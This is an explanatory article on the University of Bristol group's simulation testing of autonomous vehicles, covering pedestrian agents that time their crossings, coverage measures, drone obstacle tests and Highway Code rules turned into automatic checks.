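# Kerstin Eder's agency-directed simulation testing of autonomous vehicles

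## Why Eder's group tests vehicles with simulated scenarios

Kerstin Eder is a professor of computer science at the University of Bristol. She works on verification, which means gaining confidence that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which means checking that it does what its users and society need, beyond those requirements. With Greg Chance, Abanoub Ghobrial and other Bristol colleagues, she developed a way to use computer simulation to test autonomous vehicles (AVs), whose software makes the driving decisions. In this method, which the group calls agency-directed test generation, simulated pedestrians respond to the vehicle and choose when to step into the road, so demanding situations arise more often than they would by chance.

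Much of the method comes from chip design, where Eder started. She took her doctorate at Bristol in 1998 and has verified chip designs with leading semiconductor companies, according to her biography in Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir's *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (2019). She still teaches the subject, and in 2006 she set up a master's degree in microelectronics with local chip companies, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Kerstin Eder*. Her two projects since 2024 concern electronics and factories more than roads. APRIL applies AI to the design and testing of electronics, and Co-AIMS is a hub, led by the University of Birmingham, on using AI to cut waste in manufacturing.

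### What the group took from chip design

Chip engineers simulate a design to verify it before it is manufactured. Verification can take up to 70% of the effort of designing a semiconductor, according to an estimate cited in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019). The engineers write a testbench, which is software that feeds situations to the system under test, records what happens and checks the response.

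Engineers can't simulate every possible input, so they have to choose which ones to test. Tests written by hand work well but take a lot of engineering time. Letting a program pick inputs at random takes less effort. In practice the choices are pseudo-random. A fixed starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence, so an engineer who finds a failure can reproduce it exactly. Early on, random tests exercise a lot of a design quickly. Later, many of them are invalid or uninteresting, and engineers have to add constraints by hand or derive tests from a model of the system's surroundings.

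The engineers measure coverage to decide when to stop testing. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) defines coverage as the extent to which tests have explored a system's design. There are several kinds, including code coverage, which counts the program statements that ran, and assertion coverage, which counts the assertions that were checked. An assertion is a machine-checkable statement of what the system must do. It often applies only when some precondition holds, so if no test meets the precondition, the assertion is never checked. In coverage-driven verification, the engineers look at what their tests have missed and design the next batch to fill the gaps. In *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues took this method from chip testing and applied it to a robot that hands objects to people. The method was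 next applied to vehicles.

An AV is harder to test than a chip, partly because the range of possible surroundings is much larger, and partly because of timing. Chance and colleagues class the AV as a "responder", a system that keeps reacting to its surroundings while it pursues its own task. Suppose a test script sends a pedestrian into the road eight seconds after the start. If the vehicle has slowed for a parked van, the pedestrian will have crossed before it arrives, and the vehicle never has to react to them. Unlike the script, a simulated pedestrian that reacts to the vehicle can adjust to the delay. Eder argues more generally in *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* that a test environment should contain the same sort of agency that the machine will meet in use.

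### The argument for scenarios

The obvious way to find out whether an AV is safe is to drive it a great deal and count the crashes. The case for testing by scenario (a sequence of traffic scenes developing over time, with specified road users and goals) goes roughly like this:

- Showing that an AV is as safe as a human driver takes more miles than anyone can drive before launch.
- Most of those miles would be uneventful and would tell the tester little.
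- A simulator can produce rare, dangerous events on demand, with nobody at risk.

So testers should work out which situations matter and simulate those.

For the mileage, the group cites Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013 American roads saw 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock ask how far AVs would have to drive without a single death before a tester could claim, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher than that. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of getting through n miles without one is then (1 − F)ⁿ. The tester needs n large enough that a vehicle with a death rate of F would have only a 5% chance of so clean a record:

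(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so the answer simplifies to −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, with a one-in-twenty chance of causing none. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

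The calculation depends on some assumptions, and most of them make the number look smaller than it would be in practice:

- Nobody dies. With one death on the record, Kalra and Paddock's more general formula pushes the requirement up to roughly 435 million miles.
- Every mile carries the same independent risk, whether it is an empty road at noon or a wet junction at closing time.
- The benchmark is the American rate for all motor vehicles, motorcycles included. Chance and colleagues note that the British rate in 2018 was about half the American one, which would double the distance.
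- The software stays the same throughout. Koopman and colleagues point out that fixing a fault creates a new build, which may have new faults, so testing would have to start again.

The result is also only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could show that an AV has them no more often than human drivers do.

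The mileage argument has aged less well than one might expect, but it still seems right about what a developer can show before releasing cars to consumers, which was the question Kalra and Paddock asked at RAND. The robotaxi company Waymo has published a safety analysis covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in the year, a fleet covers Kalra and Paddock's distance in about 16 months. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, and the argument applies with more force to a developer that has only a few prototypes.

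Recent events also support the claim that the kind of miles a vehicle drives matters more than the number. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. A fleet can have a good average over hundreds of millions of miles and still have a weakness in one uncommon situation. Koopman and colleagues conclude that testers should choose cases by risk, meaning how likely a situation is combined with how much harm it could do. If testers go by likelihood alone, a rare scenario that could kill someone gets too little testing.

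A simulator gives the tester control over road layout, weather and every other road user, so an event that a test driver might meet once a year can happen in every run.

Koopman and colleagues discuss simulation at more length in their report, which the self-driving company Five AI published as a proposal for certifying driverless vehicles in Britain. Eder was one of thirteen contributors, four of whom listed an affiliation with the company. The contributors put simulation at the core of any effective verification programme and would use road testing to discover hazards that nobody had thought to specify. A simulator can replay a scenario recorded on the road, vary its details to look for new failures, or generate scenarios that no one has yet recorded. It can run much faster than real time if it tests only the planning software, but it may run much slower than real time if it has to render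 realistic camera, radar and laser images for the whole system. The contributors also warn that the same test can give different results on two runs, so testers may need to repeat it, and they regard how good a simulation has to be as a critical question.

They also acknowledge that steering tests towards difficult cases is good for finding defects but gives a poor estimate of how often the vehicle would fail overall. This seems to me the main limit on the argument. Scenario tests can replace a lot of uninformative driving, but they do not provide the bound on deaths per mile that the 275 million miles would have given.

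### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

To produce the scenarios, the group uses a type of program called a belief-desire-intention agent, named after the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human reasoning. Beliefs are stored statements about the world, such as "the person has asked for a table leg". Desires are goals. Intentions are the plans that the program has selected to run, and each plan has a condition specifying which beliefs and goals must be present before it can start. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, picks a plan whose condition holds and carries it out, often acquiring a new goal as a result. A tester can therefore change what an agent does by changing its beliefs, and can trace afterwards why it did it.

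In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) tried this on a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a leg, and the robot picks one up and holds it out. Three sensors then indicate whether the person is looking at the leg, is pulling on it and has a hand on it. The robot should let go if all three readings are positive and hold on otherwise. The software they tested had 264 program statements.

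The researchers modelled the person, the sensors and the robot's own code as agents, and added another agent that only gave beliefs to the others. There were 38 beliefs to choose from: four for the number of legs requested, two for whether the person gets bored, and 32 for combinations of sensor readings. These form about 275 billion possible subsets, most of them useless because a handover succeeds only if the right steps happen in the right order and in time. The researchers compared choosing beliefs by hand, pseudo-randomly within groups, and by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries selections and receives a reward when they trigger more of the agents' plans. The learning took about three hours to settle. As a baseline, they generated pseudo-random sequences of the simulated person's commands without using agents.

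All three agent-based methods reached the highest possible code coverage, while the baseline did not execute some branches of the code. The assertion results are more mixed. The table shows two of the four requirements: the robot must release the leg when all the sensors indicate readiness, and it must not close its hand when the person's hand is too close.

| How the researchers made the tests | Tests | Tests that checked the release rule | Tests that broke the hand-closing rule |
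|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Agents, beliefs chosen pseudo-randomly | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Agents, beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Pseudo-random commands, no agents | 100 | 1 | 20 |

The agents were clearly better at getting the robot into the situation where the release rule applies. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the learning method outperforms existing approaches in coverage, test diversity and automation, and the results support the claim about coverage. But the crude baseline produced the most violations of the hand-closing rule, and the only violation of the release rule, in which the robot let go of a leg too slowly, came from the beliefs chosen by hand. Reaching a test situation more often is not the same as finding more faults, which matters for the group's later experiment with pedestrians because it measured only how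 often tests reached the situation.

A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016), compared the agents with model checking, an established technique that searches a formal model for paths to a chosen state. According to Eder, the agent models were smaller and more intuitive to write, and their coverage was at least as good.

In the table study, the agents ran for a few seconds before the simulation, and their exchanges became a script for the simulated person to follow. Araiza-Illan and colleagues wanted to run the agents during the simulation instead, so that the agents could react to what the robot did. This change is much more urgent when testing a moving vehicle.

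### Pods and delivery vans

The vehicle work developed within two industrial projects. Both received money from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit.

CAPRI aimed to build driverless pods for places such as airports, hospitals and shopping centres. The engineering firm AECOM led the project's 20 partners. It secured more than £4.2 million in funding, according to AECOM's *Connected and Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation (CAPRI)*. The project planned four trials, starting on a private airfield near Bristol and ending on the roads of London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. ROBOPILOT concerned an electric delivery van from the manufacturer Arrival, which led a consortium that included the parcel company UPS.

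Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* describes the Bristol team's task in both projects as devising and then running the verification and validation software for the vehicle's decision-making system, with extensive use of simulation. For CAPRI, Eder's laboratory described the aim as a "Digital MOT", after Britain's annual roadworthiness test. The University of Bristol's *CAPRI (Connected & Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation)* explains that researchers at Warwick would supply knowledge of how accidents happen, and that the method had to turn that knowledge into tests that finish in a reasonable time.

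CAPRI finished in 2020 after three years. By then its pods had carried passengers in busy pedestrian areas, and on private roads with a remote steward (ITS International, 2020). Arrival got as far as demonstrating its van driving itself around a British parcel depot, according to New Atlas' *Arrival's delivery van demos its autonomous chops at a UK parcel depot*. Chance and colleagues say the two projects partly funded their 2019 paper, which was the first to put the test agents on a simulated street.

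## How simulated pedestrians generate tests

The simulated street is straight and 99 m long, with two lanes, a pavement on each side and no other traffic. Chance and colleagues divide it into a grid of 12 by 66 square cells, each 1.5 m across. The AV drives along the left-hand lane at 9 m/s (about 20 mph), or six cells per second. Between 1 and 20 pedestrians start at random places on the pavements and walk at 1.4 m/s, roughly one cell per second. The simulation advances in one-second ticks, so the AV reaches the end of the road after 11 ticks.

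The AV never brakes or turns, whatever the pedestrians do, so the results concern the pedestrians alone.

### What counts as a successful test

The experiment is based on the assertion that the AV must not hit a pedestrian who enters its path if it has room to brake or steer away. The group represented the precondition, that the AV has enough room, as a stretch of road that moves along in front of the vehicle.

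At 20 mph, or about 9 m/s, the AV needs 12 m to stop. The group takes this figure from the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. At that speed the AV covers 12 m in 12 / 9 = 1.33 seconds. The group treats a collision with anyone who steps out within 12 m as unavoidable, so such a test would reveal little about the software. The precondition zone is the next 9 m, the distance the AV covers in one tick. It runs from 12 m to 21 m ahead of the vehicle, or 1.33 to 2.33 seconds away.

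A run ends with a successful test when a pedestrian enters the zone. If the AV reaches the end of the road first, the run is unsuccessful.

### Four ways to cross a road

Chance and colleagues compared four behaviours:

- **Random.** At every tick, the pedestrian stands still or moves forward, backward, left or right, at random.
- **Constrained random.** The pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses at a random moment.
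- **Proximity.** The pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses when the AV comes within 15 cells.
- **Election.** The trigger is the same, but only the pedestrian closest to the AV crosses.

The random and constrained random behaviours are forms of pseudo-random test generation, while proximity and election are agency-directed. The group wrote all four in Jason, an interpreter for belief-desire-intention agents. They ran each behaviour 1,000 times from the same list of starting positions, so no behaviour had an advantage from where its agents were placed.

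The program measures the 15-cell trigger radius by adding the cells along the road to the cells across it. If the pedestrian is almost straight ahead, that is 22.5 m, just beyond the far edge of the precondition zone. The AV then gets too close to stop in little more than a second, which gives the pedestrian time for about one step. On these figures, only pedestrians on the AV's own side can produce a successful test by waiting for the trigger. Those on the far pavement must first cross the other lane, which takes about four seconds, and the AV covers 24 cells in that time. A wider trigger might have helped them, but Chance and colleagues report results for this radius only.

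### Results with three pedestrians

| Behaviour | Successful tests | CPU time (s) | Ticks to a successful test | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 0.09 | 9.11 | 23 |
| Constrained random | 56.0% | 0.08 | 8.83 | 82 |
| Proximity | 85.5% | 0.37 | 6.79 | 86 |
| Election | 71.7% | 0.49 | 6.59 | 235 |

The CPU time is the average time the computer spends calculating the pedestrians' actions in a successful test. With 1,000 runs, chance could move each success rate by about three percentage points either way, so the ranking is reliable.

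Proximity beats election because every pedestrian in range sets off, not just one, so if one mistimes the crossing, another may still time it correctly. With a single pedestrian on the street, the two behaviours should do equally well. Election came out 2.2% ahead in that case, which is probably noise.

The advantage of both agency-directed behaviours shrinks as the street fills up. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each pedestrian independently has a chance p of entering the zone during a run. The chance that at least one of n pedestrians does so is then

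1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The results for three pedestrians imply that p is about 17% for random, 24% for constrained random and 47% for proximity. (The formula doesn't apply to election, in which only one pedestrian ever crosses.) With ten pedestrians, the same formula predicts successful tests in 84%, 94% and more than 99% of runs. The gap narrows because one pedestrian is more likely to end up in front of the car when more of them are moving at random. These predictions agree with Chance and colleagues' observation that the random behaviours lag well behind only when there are fewer than ten pedestrians.

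The agents are most useful on a quiet street. A tester could instead fill the road with pedestrians who walk at random, but each extra pedestrian takes computing time, and a crowd in the road is a different test from one person stepping off a kerb.

### Checking the claims

Chance and colleagues conclude that their approach generates twice as many effective tests as a pseudo-random one. This is right for proximity compared with random (85.5 / 42.7 = 2.0), but random is a weak baseline because its pedestrians move around without any aim. Constrained random is a fairer baseline, and the group included it because its pedestrians differ from the proximity ones only in when they cross. Compared with constrained random, proximity generates about 1.5 times as many effective tests and election about 1.3 times as many.

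A 50% increase is still worth four extra lines of code. Election needs another 149 lines and gives fewer successful tests, and Chance and colleagues warn of diminishing returns from more complex agents.

**Does it save time?** The proximity pedestrians take more computing but reach a successful test sooner. Which effect wins depends on how long the simulator needs to calculate one tick. Compared with constrained random, proximity costs an extra 0.37 − 0.08 = 0.29 seconds of CPU time and saves 8.83 − 6.79 = 2.04 ticks. It therefore pays for itself if a tick takes longer than

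0.29 / 2.04 ≈ 0.14 seconds

This ignores failed runs. Counting them would favour proximity, because each failed run lasts all 11 ticks and constrained random has three times as many. If the pedestrians use as much CPU time per tick in failed runs as in successful ones, the threshold falls to roughly 0.04 seconds. A tick represents one second of driving, so a simulator running in real time takes far longer per tick than either figure. The extra computing is almost certainly worthwhile in a detailed 3D simulator, though it may not be on a bare grid.

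Chance and colleagues also claim that the tests are more realistic, but the evidence for this is thin. Their score gives a pedestrian 100 points for entering the precondition zone and deducts one point for every tick that passes and five for every tick spent in the road. They reason that people mostly walk on pavements, but the score uses no data on real pedestrians. The group also regards proximity as less realistic than election, since several people may set off at once, yet the two behaviours get almost the same score, so the score is a poor measure of realism.

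A deeper problem is that proximity pedestrians don't behave like typical pedestrians, who become less willing to cross as a vehicle gets closer. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) used simulated pedestrians that an earlier study had checked against human behaviour. About 10% of them crossed first when the AV was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did at 18 seconds. (They started 2 m back from the kerb, so they needed more time than someone already standing at the edge.) A proximity pedestrian waits until the AV is at most 2.5 seconds away and then steps out. Some people do walk into traffic, and an AV has to cope with them, so these are still reasonable edge cases.

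The group also multiplied the realism score by the success rate to get a combined score, but the reported results are too inconsistent to rely on. Chance and colleagues write that proximity does better than election with up to four pedestrians, yet in their table for three pedestrians, election scores 1.470 and proximity 0.540. The peer-reviewed version has the same mismatch.

The experiment can't show whether the tests find faults. Chance and colleagues state that they did not consider whether the AV passed or failed. Their AV never brakes, so it has no collision-avoidance software that could fail. They list effectiveness at detecting failures as the first property of a good test, but they measure the share of runs that meet the precondition. The two diverged in Eder's earlier tests of the table-assembling robot, and they could diverge here too. If an AV handles pedestrians at 15 m well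 but has trouble with people who hesitate halfway across, a thousand prompt crossings won't reveal the problem.

Because the vehicle's speed is constant, the experiment also doesn't test the more interesting claim, that it helps to react to an unpredictable vehicle. The case for agents was that a script can't adjust when the vehicle slows down or gets held up, but this vehicle does neither. A script could use the starting positions to calculate in advance when a pedestrian should step out, and it might match or beat the agents. The experiment does show that well-timed crossings work better than badly timed ones.

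### Pedestrians that learn

Chance presented several extensions in a 2022 talk, *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification*. The main one replaces the hand-written crossing rule with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. To keep the problem small, the pedestrian uses a few features, such as whether the AV is moving towards it, instead of learning a separate value for every arrangement of the grid, and it learns in about ten runs.

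The Q-learning pedestrians had the highest success rate of any behaviour, at 94.4%. They needed 1.71 seconds of CPU time, more than four times as much as proximity, and took slightly longer to reach a successful test (7.31 ticks against 6.79). Counting failed runs, they save less than one tick per successful test. By the same rough method as above, they would reduce total computing time only if each tick took more than about two seconds to calculate. Their greater advantage is that, to test a different assertion, the engineer can change the goal that earns the reward and let the pedestrians learn again, rather than work out a new rule by hand. The program is 251 lines long, hardly longer than the one for election.

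Chance also tried to improve where the pedestrians start. The program builds up a map of the positions that led to successful tests in the past, and then favours those positions in new runs. Chance reports these effects:

| Behaviour | Gain in success rate | CPU time before (s) | CPU time after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.0% | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Proximity | 10.8% | 9.04 | 13.7 |
| Election | 13.3% | 12.3 | 17.3 |

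The agency-directed pedestrians use 40 to 50% more CPU time for a gain of a little over 10%. These figures may not capture another drawback. If the program keeps returning to places that worked before, the tests may become more alike, making it harder to find a fault that appears only from an unusual starting position.

CAV-Gym, the group's later test environment, drops the grid and lets road users move continuously. The stopping distance and the precondition zone change as the vehicle's state changes, and the environment includes bus stops, pedestrian crossings and road users hidden from view. The vehicle can also be a Q-learning agent instead of a block moving down the road, which partly answers the objection about constant speed.

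Finally, the group moved its trained pedestrians into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. It had trained them in a two-dimensional world first because training there is much faster. In CARLA, the group used the pedestrians to test the real controller of the CAPRI pod. This was the first time the method had tested software that could pass or fail. Chance describes this as proving the agent but gives no success rate or failure count.

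Each simulator has its own interfaces, so moving agents between simulators usually means rewriting code. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) packaged a simulated driver using open standards, and it behaved consistently in three simulators, including CARLA.

### Random obstacles for drones

Eder has more recently returned to pseudo-random test generation, this time for drones. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) tested PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that steers a drone around obstacles. The tester places blocks in the drone's way, and a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a block.

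Their generator places a first block across the flight path, off-centre and at an angle, because the drone's software favours routes that point towards the goal and will go round the short end. It places a second block at right angles to the first, close enough to force the drone into an S-bend. It picks the first block's length, angle and position at random within narrow ranges.

A full simulation of one flight takes several minutes, so Shrinah and Eder first run each test in a simplified simulator. Only tests that look dangerous there go on to the full simulator. The simplified version uses the drone's real route-planning software but replaces the physics with a few assumptions, such as a top speed of 3 m/s. Shrinah and Eder describe it as ten times faster. *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) reports that 1,000 tests take about 100 hours in the full simulator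 and 1.5 hours in the simplified one, which makes it more than sixty times faster.

The generator was the overall winner of two drone-testing competitions in 2025. The organisers scored 57 of its tests, up to 20 on each of three missions, and 24 of them brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle, according to figures in Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*. A rival, PALM, had 40 such tests out of 60 but scored much lower because the rules reward closer approaches, fewer obstacles and shorter flights.

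The group is known for beating random tests with agents, but it won with a random generator in the drone tests because the blocks don't move and so can't react to the drone as agents would. The researchers had also already built their knowledge of how the drone tends to behave into the placement of the blocks. The drone tests also measure how the vehicle behaves, which the pedestrian experiment did not.

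In the 2026 paper, Shrinah and colleagues use a small neural network to predict how close the drone will come to an obstacle. They trained it on 2,716 random tests of one reference flight, of which 265 (about 10%) were dangerous. When they used the network to choose which tests to simulate, 375 of 900 (42%) were dangerous. The 42% comes from three other missions, so the two rates are not quite comparable. On those missions, the network's typical error was between 0.7 and 1.5 m. That is large relative to a 1.5 m threshold, so the full simulator still has to confirm each result. The resulting flight paths were among the least varied in the 2026 competition, even though the obstacle layouts were the most varied.

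### Other test generators in 2026

Newer work tries harder to make simulated pedestrians behave like people. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained pedestrians in CARLA with human limits on eyesight and reaction time. Unlike the Bristol realism score, their evaluation looked for ten behaviours that researchers have documented in real people, such as accepting smaller gaps after a long wait or stepping back from danger halfway across.

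In their study, Wang, Dogar and colleagues simulated 100 different pedestrians and searched for the timing that brought each one closest to a collision with the AV. Only eight came within 1.5 seconds of it, measured as the time between the two passing the point where their paths crossed. The researchers used those eight cases to tune how early the AV brakes, then repeated the tuning with an exaggerated jaywalker who dashes out and freezes. Both versions of the AV kept a safe margin, but the one tuned on the jaywalker braked sharply in 38% of encounters, compared with 17% for the other, and lost five times as much time. The results suggest that pedestrians who step out at the worst moment are fine for finding faults, but that unrealistic pedestrians will make the AV overly cautious if the developer also adjusts it to pass the tests.

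Other groups search for dangerous scenarios directly. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) look for starting positions that are likely to lead to a safety violation, then let the other road users react to the AV as it drives. This resembles Chance's learned starting positions, but the search also pushes candidates away from each other so that they don't all end up in the same spot. In CARLA, their method raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.68% over existing ones.

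A tester who already knows which situation to create may not need a search. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), the tester writes a description such as "one car overtakes another". A logic solver finds a plan that fits the description, and a monitor checks whether the simulated cars did what the description requires.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most clearly with the 2019 experiment because it counts failures. The researchers ran 20,635 tests on the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and varied the behaviour of one nearby vehicle to steer the search towards failures. They found 520 cases in which the AV crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its task. They traced these to 15 faults, including one that left the car stationary after it had stopped at a stop sign and recalculated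 its route. Patching four of the faults eliminated the failures they caused.

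## How driving rules become automatic checks

Crashes are easy to count, but an AV can drive badly without crashing. It might pull out to overtake when a lorry is coming towards it, and avoid a collision only because the lorry brakes. To detect this, a testbench needs a standard of good driving that a computer can apply. The pedestrian experiment had a single assertion, about avoiding collisions, and Chance and colleagues never checked whether the AV met it.

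In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021), Harper, Chance and colleagues, including Eder, use the Highway Code as their standard and turn its rules into assertions that a computer can monitor in a simulator or on a real road. Some rules translate directly. For example, a 30 mph limit becomes the condition that the AV's speed never exceeds 30 mph. Others need a physical model first because they aren't worded in terms an engineer can measure.

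### From Rule 162 to a verdict

Rule 162 covers what drivers should check before they overtake. One requirement is that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead". Getting from those words to a pass or fail takes several steps:

1. An engineer decides what the words mean. A reasonable reading is that the AV must be able to get past and back into its lane before it comes too close to anything travelling the other way.
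2. The engineer writes this as a logical condition. If the AV is about to overtake, the clear distance in front of it must be at least the "safe distance ahead".
3. The condition becomes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database is geospatial, meaning that it stores positions and shapes, so a query can find the nearest oncoming vehicle and measure the gap.
4. The computer runs the query at each time step and records whether the condition holds.

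The difficult part is deciding how much distance is safe. Harper and colleagues start from the stopping distance. Under Rule 126 of *The Official Highway Code*, drivers should never get closer than this to the vehicle in front. It is the distance the vehicle covers while the driver reacts, plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the group's figures give 7.5 + 9.2 = 16.7 m, which implies a reaction time of about 0.67 seconds and a deceleration of about 6.8 m/s².

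Overtaking needs far more room than stopping, because an oncoming vehicle keeps approaching while the AV is in the wrong lane. A simplified calculation, with illustrative numbers rather than the group's own, shows how much more. Suppose the AV travels at speed v and passes something moving at speed w. To get from safely behind it to safely in front, the AV must gain D metres on it, which takes D / (v − w) seconds. Meanwhile, the AV and an oncoming vehicle at speed u approach each other at v + u. If a gap of one stopping distance should remain at the end, then

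safe distance ahead = (v + u) × D / (v − w) + d

With D set at 30 m and the AV at 25 mph:

| What the AV passes | Speed of oncoming car | Time to pass | Safe distance ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 25 mph | 2.7 s | 77 m |
| Parked van | 40 mph | 2.7 s | 95 m |
| Cyclist at 11 mph | 25 mph | 4.8 s | 124 m |

So there is no single safe distance that an engineer could look up. The check has to recalculate it from everyone's speed.

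The calculation also assumes that the AV doesn't speed up to overtake. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) describes a system that warns drivers about unsafe overtaking on country roads. The paper offers three models of acceleration, from a constant rate to a model based on forces. The system compares the distance needed to overtake with the distance the driver can see.

The Bristol simulation left out this last factor. A check that measures only the gap to the nearest oncoming vehicle would pass an AV that overtakes on a blind bend when, by luck, nothing is coming. But under Rule 166, as the safety charity RoSPA explains, drivers shouldn't overtake if they have any doubt that they can see far enough ahead.

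### Four types of assertion

Harper and colleagues sort assertions into four types, according to when they must hold. The examples here all come from ordinary driving:

| Type | When it must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At all times | The AV stays within the speed limit |
| Precondition | Before a manoeuvre starts | The road is clear for the safe distance ahead |
| Execution condition | Throughout a manoeuvre | The AV keeps at least 1.5 m from the cyclist it is passing |
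| Postcondition | When a manoeuvre ends | The AV is back in its lane and hasn't cut in |

An AV that starts to overtake without meeting the precondition has broken the rule. "Precondition" had a different meaning in the pedestrian experiment, where a run that didn't meet it was merely uninformative.

The type also affects what the AV can do about a violation. According to *You Shall Not Pass*, a driver can abandon an overtake and drop back until the centres of the two vehicles are level, but is committed after that. If an oncoming car appears then, a check that keeps applying the precondition will report a failure, although the decision to pull out may have been sound and braking may now be the worse option.

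Most assertions are irrelevant most of the time, so the system has to select the ones that fit the situation. Some depend on location. Motorway rules, for example, apply only on motorways, and a geospatial database can match the AV's position to the type of road. Others depend on what the AV is doing and who is nearby, such as overtaking rules, which apply only when there is something to overtake.

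An AV may have a clean record on the rules about cyclists only because it never met one, so a tester needs to measure assertion coverage as well as count violations. The simulated pedestrians help with coverage, but counting violations requires the checks.

### Safety against getting there

Harper and colleagues tried their overtaking assertions in simulation and in runtime monitoring, which checks a vehicle's behaviour as it drives. They describe both experiments as initial. The experiments are better read as a demonstration that the checks can run than as evidence of how safe any particular AV is.

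The simulation had aggressive, nominal and relaxed settings. The aggressive threshold was 40.02 m, the relaxed threshold was at least 76.43 m, and the nominal threshold was in between. If two vehicles drive towards each other at 25 mph each, a 40 m gap closes in 1.8 seconds and a 76 m gap in 3.4 seconds.

The group analysed safety alongside mission performance, meaning how well the vehicle progresses on its journey. The two conflict, because an AV that accepts a 40 m gap will spend less time stuck behind slow traffic but have less room for error. The Highway Code doesn't specify how large the gap should be, only that the road should be "sufficiently clear". The aggressive and relaxed settings each put a number on those words, and a 60 m gap is enough on the first but too short on the second. A report that an AV passed Rule 162 therefore means little unless it also gives the threshold.

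The runtime experiment used video, which is harder to work from because a camera shows only what is in view, whereas a simulator can supply the exact position of every vehicle. If a monitor detects no oncoming car in the video, the road may be clear, or a car may be hidden behind a hedge.

Measuring mission performance helps catch an AV that avoids breaking overtaking rules by never overtaking. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes passing a test vehicle that was stuck in the middle of a one-way street because it couldn't determine whether a car being parked was an obstacle. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic and this is one anecdote, but a vehicle like that would satisfy every check on overtaking while holding up the traffic behind it.

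### Is a law-abiding AV a safe one?

The method could support a simple argument for safety. Society accepts human drivers who follow the rules of the road, so it should accept an AV that follows the same rules. Automatic checks would provide the evidence that it does. The advantages of this argument are that the rules are public, regulators already know them, and it doesn't require test-driving the AV for 275 million miles.

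But the argument only works if the rules are precise enough to check, and many aren't. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle and colleagues (2020) translated German and international rules into logic and found the same problem. Drivers must leave enough space to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but how much space that is depends on how hard a vehicle can brake, which they note isn't clearly defined and may change with the road surface. Two careful engineers could therefore turn the same rule into different checks and reach different verdicts on the same AV.

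Legislators can sometimes fix this. The Highway Code once told drivers to give cyclists as much room as they would a car, and Cycling UK wanted that wording changed. Since 2022 it has recommended at least 1.5 m at speeds up to 30 mph, which is easy to check. IAM RoadSmart's *Rule of the month* (2022) adds that drivers must now wait behind if they can't leave the necessary space. Harper and colleagues worked from the 2012 edition, so their assertions would need updating, as would any developer's whenever the Highway Code changes.

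Rules can also conflict with each other or with common sense. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed whether AVs should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. A driver might mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, but an assertion that forbids this outright would fail an AV that did the same.

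Myers and Saigol propose a solution in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020). If everyone else behaves reasonably, the AV must obey the traffic rules and must not cause a collision. If someone else behaves unreasonably, the tester scores how serious the AV's violation was instead of automatically failing the AV. Reducing a safety margin always counts as less serious than a collision. This seems better than treating every rule as absolute, but someone has to define "reasonably", which is no easier than defining "sufficiently clear".

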